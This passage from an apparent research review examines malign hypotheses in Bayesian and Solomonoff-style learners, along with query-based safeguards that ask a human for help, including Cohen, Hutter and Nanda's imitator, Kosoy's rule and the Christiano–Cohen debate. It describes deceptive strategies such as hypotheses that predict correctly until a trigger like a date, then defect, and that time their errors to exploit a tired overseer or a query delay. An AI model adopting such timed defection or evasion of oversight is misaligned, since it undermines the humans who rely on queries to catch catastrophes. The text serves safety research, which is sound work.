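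An AI that already knew its goals could ignore the possibility that it is in a simulation and act as if it were outside, where its actions have more influence. Kosoy was concerned about an AI that still has to learn its goals by watching people. The simulators could lead it to conclude that what looks like a human is really something else, with values that suit the simulators. Filtering out all simulation hypotheses would help, but it is unclear how to define them formally.

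Kosoy's argument requires only that a system reason well about unusual possibilities. To rely on the error bound, the system must also learn in roughly the way the theorem describes. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger objected in 2021 that neural networks don't learn this way. Training is a local search that adjusts the parameters of one network a little at a time, while a Bayesian learner keeps every hypothesis and averages over them. Bushnaq's bound for neural networks is open to the same objection, because it applies to an average over all parameter settings and not to the single network that training produces.

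Hubinger thought that training might be closer to picking the most probable hypothesis than to averaging over hypotheses. If the prior odds favor the malign hypothesis 2 to 1, a Bayesian average gives the false bit a probability of two-thirds, but a system that keeps only the most probable hypothesis follows the malign one completely. If the odds are 1 to 2, that system ignores the malign hypothesis. Training several networks and comparing them might recover some of the benefit of averaging, but Hubinger expected networks from the same training process to behave similarly.

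Kosoy replied that any algorithm that learns from a reasonable amount of data across a rich enough range of worlds has to approximate Bayesian learning, and proposed training a predictor on artificial worlds drawn from a simple prior. If the real world were another draw from the same prior, the predictor couldn't distinguish training from use, and success in n full-length trial runs would reduce the chance of failure to around 1/n. Reducing it to one in a million would take about a million runs.

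Hubinger doubted that a competitive system could do without real data, such as text from the internet. A network could use that data to work out whether a certain year had arrived, or whether anyone had yet factored a certain very large number, and behave well until then. Kosoy's guarantee assumes that the real world is a typical draw from the training prior, and Hubinger seriously questioned whether that assumption was practical.

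A separate difficulty is that every computable predictor fails at every step on some computable sequence. One such sequence always continues with whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor then never gives the true bit a probability above one half, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step. The philosopher Sven Neth builds on this argument, which goes back to Hilary Putnam, in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. Defenders of the universal prior say that its dependence on the choice of programming language matters little because all versions converge in the long run, and that although nobody can compute it, computable approximations exist. Neth argues that they can't use both defences at once, because two approximations may rule out different sequences, and more data can then drive them towards complete disagreement.

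Bushnaq's capped learner is computable, so such a sequence exists for it too. This doesn't contradict the bound, which limits the learner's error only relative to programs within the caps, and none of those predicts the sequence well. A program that generates the sequence by this method has to run the learner, which runs every program in its class, and that takes far longer than the cap allows.

Sterkenburg doubts that the ideal gives much guidance. For any working prediction method, one can choose a programming language and finite limits under which it counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. Calling a neural network an approximation therefore gives almost no information about it, and is not enough to show that either the bound's reassurance or Christiano's warning applies to it. Sterkenburg recommends studying a learner's actual inductive bias, the assumptions that lead it to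 prefer some patterns to others.

Sterkenburg discusses the finding by Mingard and colleagues that networks with random parameters tend to compute functions that a standard compression algorithm can shorten. Sterkenburg regards this as only a starting point, because a preference for patterns that one algorithm can compress is not the universal prior. The relevant odds for a trained network depend on its own bias, and description lengths on a universal machine don't give those odds.

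## Bounding the chance of a single catastrophe by asking for help

How useful a total error bound is depends on how much harm a single decision can do. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Let ρ be the most that one decision can change the value of the outcome, and let k be the number of decisions a system makes before its developers can retrain it on new data. Christiano aims to lose no more than about ρk√T over T decisions, compared with a system that always decides well. Suppose a system makes a million decisions, each of which can lose a millionth of everything at stake, and makes ten decisions before it can be retrained. The formula then allows a loss of about 1% of the total. The formula guarantees nothing if one decision can lose everything, because it then allows a loss of 10,000 times the total.

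Christiano therefore split the problem of making AI safe into low-stakes decisions and catastrophes, and started with low-stakes decisions because they were easier to define. These can still be dangerous, since a society might deteriorate in thousands of small steps that nobody understands. But a bound on total error is the right kind of guarantee for low-stakes decisions.

Cohen, Kosoy and others have proposed a different kind of bound for catastrophes. It limits the probability of each dangerous event, but it requires queries, which are steps where the system asks a human instead of acting on its own prediction.

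### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes a system that learns to act as a particular human would. Each of its hypotheses gives a probability for every action the human might take after any history. The system gets no practice runs or resets. At each step it does the following:

1. It updates the weights of the hypotheses by Bayes' rule, using only the steps at which the human chose the action.
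2. It ranks the hypotheses by weight. It keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number set by the designers.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives, and takes the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually sum to less than one. With the probability left over, it queries, and the human picks the action.

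Suppose there are two actions and two kept hypotheses. One hypothesis gives the actions probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%. The imitator takes the first action with probability 60% and the second with probability 10%, and asks for help the remaining 30% of the time.

In the earlier case, a malign hypothesis has 1024 times the weight of the true one. While the two agree, the imitator acts on their shared prediction. At step T, each gives zero probability to the action the other predicts, so both minimums are zero and the human decides. The malign hypothesis predicted the wrong action, so it loses all its weight. A Bayesian mixture would have taken the false action with probability 99.9%. The imitator avoids that action as long as α is below about one in a thousand, because the true hypothesis then stays in the set.

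*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (Cohen, 2021) presented the method to AI safety researchers, and the discussion below the post covers most of the objections to it. Cohen noted there that a system that predicts the effects of actions it never takes can err repeatedly because of the same hypothesis, as in the earlier example of the two medicines. By contrast, the imitator's hypotheses predict only what the human will do, and every query tests them.

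### What Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved

The results assume that the true hypothesis is among those considered, with some prior weight w. If the human's choices are partly random, the true hypothesis can lose weight through bad luck, but the chance that its weight ever falls below a fraction δ of its starting value is at most δ. So the chance that the true hypothesis ever leaves the kept set is at most α/w, which is 0.1% if α is a thousandth of w. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses the same fact to bound the probability of harm at every step. While the true hypothesis is in the kept set, the real probability of harm is at most the highest probability that any kept hypothesis gives.

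The imitator's safety comes from giving each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the kept set assigns to it. While the true hypothesis is in that set, the imitator is no more likely than the human to take any given action on its own, and it never takes an action that the human would never take. Queries raise an action's probability slightly, because the human may also choose it when asked. If the imitator queries with probability q, the action's total probability is at most 1 + q times its probability with the human in charge. These factors multiply over time. For instance, if the query probabilities never sum to more than 10, the combined factor is at most e^10, or about 22,000. An event with a one-in-a-trillion chance under the human then has at most a one-in-45-million chance under the imitator.

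Theorem 5 of the paper covers the general case. Let p be the probability that a bad event happens within t steps if the human chooses every action. The theorem also requires that the environment and the human respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Then the probability that the event happens under the imitator, while the true hypothesis stays in the kept set, is at most

t²s / [ln(t²s/27p) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t²s/27p)^(1/3))]³,

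where s = |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12) and |A| is the number of possible actions. This limit goes to zero as p does, but extremely slowly, since p appears only inside logarithms.

Theorem 1 implies that the cubes of the query probabilities, summed over all steps, have an expected total of at most s. The query probability therefore cannot stay above any fixed level forever, although the number of queries may be infinite. For example, a query probability of 1/√n at step n satisfies a bound of this kind. It produces about 2,000 queries in the first million steps, and the queries never stop entirely.

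### The travel agency experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the agent says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3^12 = 531,441 hypotheses. A client quits once the recommendations so far are over 100 times more likely under some other set of probabilities than under the correct set.

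With α set to 10^-14, the imitator averaged 486.75 queries (± 52.63) per run over 20 runs of 2^15 = 32,768 steps, and no client ever quit. Clients want a recommendation at only three steps in eight, so the human had to make about 4% of the recommendations. At step 1,000 of one run, the best-supported hypothesis gave one combination of features a probability of 0.22, and other kept hypotheses gave it from 0.11 to 0.44. The imitator cautiously used the lowest of these values, 0.11.

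The proven bounds are far weaker than this. If all the hypotheses start with equal weight, s is about 2 × 10^50. The limit in Theorem 5 then falls below 1 only for events whose probability under the human has more than 10^19 zeros after the decimal point. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and do not know whether a better proof could reduce it. The experiment also contains no malign hypotheses, since every hypothesis keeps the same probabilities throughout. It measures the effect of ordinary uncertainty but does not test timed errors.

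The guarantee depends heavily on α. In the 2021 discussion, Koen Holtman imagined ten billion equally weighted hypotheses that all predict correctly until the same step, when all but the true one predict an action that would kill the operator. With α at 10^-4, the kept set holds 10,000 hypotheses, and the true one has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. With α at 10^-11, the set holds all ten billion, and the imitator asks for help. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but they have no general method for estimating w. They suggest that an initial period in which the human makes every decision would raise the true hypothesis's weight. Hypotheses that make mistakes early would lose weight during this period, but malign hypotheses would predict it correctly, so their weight relative to the true one would not change.

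### Kosoy's rule

Kosoy proposed a simpler rule in the same discussion, for a human who always does the same thing in the same situation and has two possible actions. The designers supply δ, a lower limit on the true hypothesis's prior weight, and ε, an upper limit on the combined prior weight of all malign hypotheses. The system discards every hypothesis that has a prior weight below δ or that the human's answers have contradicted. For each action, it then adds up the prior weights of the remaining hypotheses that predict it. The system takes an action if its total exceeds the other's by more than ε, or if no remaining hypothesis predicts the other action. Otherwise it asks the human.

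The rule works because removing all the malign hypotheses would change the lead by at most ε. An action that leads by more than ε would still lead without them, so they did not affect the choice. If all remaining hypotheses agree on an action, it is the one the human would take, because the true hypothesis is among them. The system may still make ordinary mistakes. Kosoy assumes that a predictor free of malign hypotheses is safe, but also pointed out that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action came from a different harmless hypothesis.

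The queries fall into two phases. The system queries only when the weights of the two sides are within ε of each other, so while the total remaining weight is much larger than ε, each answer removes about half of it. This first phase takes about log₂(1/ε) queries. In the second phase, each answer removes at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more, so about ε/δ further queries are enough. If δ is 2^-100 and ε is 2^-90, the total is roughly 90 + 1,024, or 1,100 queries.

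The prior odds, which determined the size of a timed error, are at most ε/δ. With odds of 1024 to 1, Kosoy's system avoids the error by making about a thousand extra queries. Christiano agreed that this settled the number of queries for a predictable human. For a human whose choices are partly random, he expected the number to grow with the square of the odds, because malign hypotheses could then do harm through small shifts in probability. Odds of 1024 to 1 would then require about a million queries.

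### How many queries malign hypotheses can force

Christiano's main concern was a hard case with N decisions and N hypotheses about the human, only one of which is true. At nearly every decision, a single false hypothesis implies a wrong action. At one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the false hypotheses imply the same catastrophic action and only the true one implies the correct action. The system cannot tell whether the one hypothesis that differs from the rest is true or false, so it has to query at essentially every decision. If each hypothesis has equal weight w, that is about 1/w queries.

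A full Bayesian average does not have this problem with scattered errors. Suppose there are 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses and each of the 1,023 false ones errs at a different step. By the total error bound, the average's log loss over all the steps is at most 10 bits. A system that follows only the heaviest hypothesis could be following the one that errs at each of those steps, and so make 1,023 errors. If w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis, total error therefore grows with log(1/w) for full averaging but can grow with 1/w for the top hypothesis alone. For a true hypothesis of 100 bits, log(1/w) is about 100 and 1/w is about 10^30. The cautious imitator resembles the second case, because a single dissenting hypothesis is enough to cause a query.

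Cohen thought the hard case was unrealistic at the start of learning. Most hypotheses would fail to predict an ordinary paragraph of text, so early observations would rule out large fractions of them. The difficult phase begins when the remaining hypotheses could all predict correctly but some deliberately err. By then, Cohen argued, the amount of help needed depends on the odds of the malign hypotheses relative to the true one, which may be far smaller than 1/w.

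Christiano gave significant probability to odds of 2^100 or more in favor of a malign model over the intended one. Odds of 2^100 correspond to a description only 100 bits shorter, which is one part in ten billion if it takes a trillion bits to describe a model. Cohen guessed that the malign model would have the longer description, since it has to work out the truth and then also decide when to depart from it.

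Cohen also replied that high odds need not mean many queries. A single malign hypothesis with a huge weight still requires only one query, because one wrong prediction eliminates it. Christiano answered that if one malign hypothesis is 100 bits shorter than the true one, there must be about 2^100 malign hypotheses that are also shorter, since one could add bits to the first. If the added bits do nothing, they don't increase the number of queries, because all the variants err at the same step and one query removes them together. But bits that change when a variant errs do increase it. Twenty such bits are enough for a different variant to err at each of a million decisions, in which case the human has to make every decision.

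They also disagreed about whether the errors would be spread out in this way. Cohen reasoned that the beings inside a malign hypothesis gain nothing from wearing out the human for the benefit of others, so they would choose the most important moments and many hypotheses would err together. Christiano replied that a moment when the system is almost sure to query is a poor time to err. If people can answer only a billion queries and there are two billion competent malign hypotheses, some of the two billion best opportunities must have at most a 50% chance of a query.

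Cohen answered that the system queries whenever the kept hypotheses disagree, so a malign hypothesis has no opportunity to cause harm without triggering a query. This is correct for the imitator as defined, which can query without limit. Christiano's scenario becomes relevant if the operators tire of answering and raise α, and Cohen acknowledged that malign hypotheses might predict correctly until that happens.

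High odds could also make the computation infeasible. Christiano expected efficient learning algorithms to run one hypothesis most of the time. Kosoy's rule has to run all the hypotheses that matter, which could multiply the amount of computation by the odds. A factor of 1,024 might be acceptable in some uses, but a factor of 2^100 is impossible in practice.

Kosoy suggested lowering the odds by changing the prior. Each hypothesis would combine simple physical laws with a randomly generated rule for reading observations out of the simulated world. The prior would favour rules that are easy to compute but penalise long ones only slightly, so beings in a simple universe would gain little from being easy to locate. Christiano was wary of this approach because an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior.

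### Irreversible errors in learning theory

Most learning theory assumes that a system can recover from any error, so it can learn by trying everything. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops that assumption and uses no prior weights on programs. In its model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of getting through all T steps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell want this chance to approach that of a human mentor as T grows, while the fraction of steps on which the system asks the mentor for help goes to zero.

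They first show that this is impossible in general. Suppose situations fall into many regions, and the right action in one gives no information about the right action in another. A system that rarely asks for help has to guess in most regions. If it guesses wrong half the time and each wrong guess carries a one-in-10,000 risk of catastrophe, its chance of surviving a million steps is about e^-50, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

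The positive result also assumes that an action the mentor would take in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one, and that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class simple enough for standard methods to learn. At each step, a standard learner proposes an action. The system takes it only if the mentor has already chosen the same action in a sufficiently similar situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. The learner's accuracy limits the number of wrong actions, and the similarity requirement limits the danger of each. The total extra risk is at most the product of these two limits, which goes to zero as T grows.

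This protection does not depend on prior odds, because the system would follow a malign hypothesis, whatever its weight, only where the mentor had done the same thing in similar circumstances. But the class of all computable behaviours is too rich for the theorem, so the result does not apply to Solomonoff induction. The system also needs a measure of similarity by which the situation at step T would count as unfamiliar.

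*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to systems that must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe, in environments where an action can change the future permanently. Its basic example is a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, a system can only guess which is which. Some earlier guarantees judged a system by how well it did from wherever it had ended up, so a system stuck with low reward forever still counted as a success. This paper instead compares where the system ends up with where the mentor would have ended up.

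The number of queries grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps require about 32,000 queries if n is 1, and over 500,000 if n is 10. Plaut and colleagues describe this rate as "only barely sublinear" and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also relies on perfect detection of unfamiliar situations, which remains an open problem.

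Some trade-off between errors and caution may be unavoidable. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) considers a predictor that may decline to answer while an adversary inserts corrupted examples. For any number a between 0 and 1, some adversary forces the predictor to make on the order of either T^a errors or T^(1−a) needless abstentions over T steps. With a = 1/2 and a million steps, that is roughly a thousand errors or a thousand needless abstentions. The result counts all errors equally, so it does not apply directly to catastrophes.

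### Is it safe to wait for an answer?

Asking for help is a safeguard only if nothing terrible happens before the answer arrives. Kosoy listed this among the assumptions behind the simple rule and said it should be questioned. In Cohen and colleagues' model, the human's choice takes effect within the same step, and the environment reacts as if the imitator had made it. That is realistic for recommending restaurants by email, but for a car in heavy traffic, stopping to ask is itself an action with consequences.

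Malign hypotheses could take advantage of the delay. Any hypothesis in the kept set can force a query by predicting something different from the others. It loses weight when the human answers, but by then the beings inside it have chosen when the system stops. Christiano also asked whether many AI systems might all stop to wait at the same time. Running a hypothesis might also do harm through physical side effects, a problem Kosoy raised that no query rule addresses. The best remedy Kosoy knew of was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program on data without decrypting them.

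*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies the case where there is no human to ask. The system can either follow an existing policy or do nothing, and the paper assumes that doing nothing is always safe. The policy works well in familiar situations, but its losses elsewhere have no upper limit. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, a system that always acts at the first step can have an infinite expected loss. The paper's cautious algorithm avoids this by acting only in situations close enough to familiar ones, and its average shortfall still goes to zero if all situations come from one fixed distribution. But when every situation is far from anything familiar, no algorithm can guarantee good average performance, and the system has to keep doing nothing.
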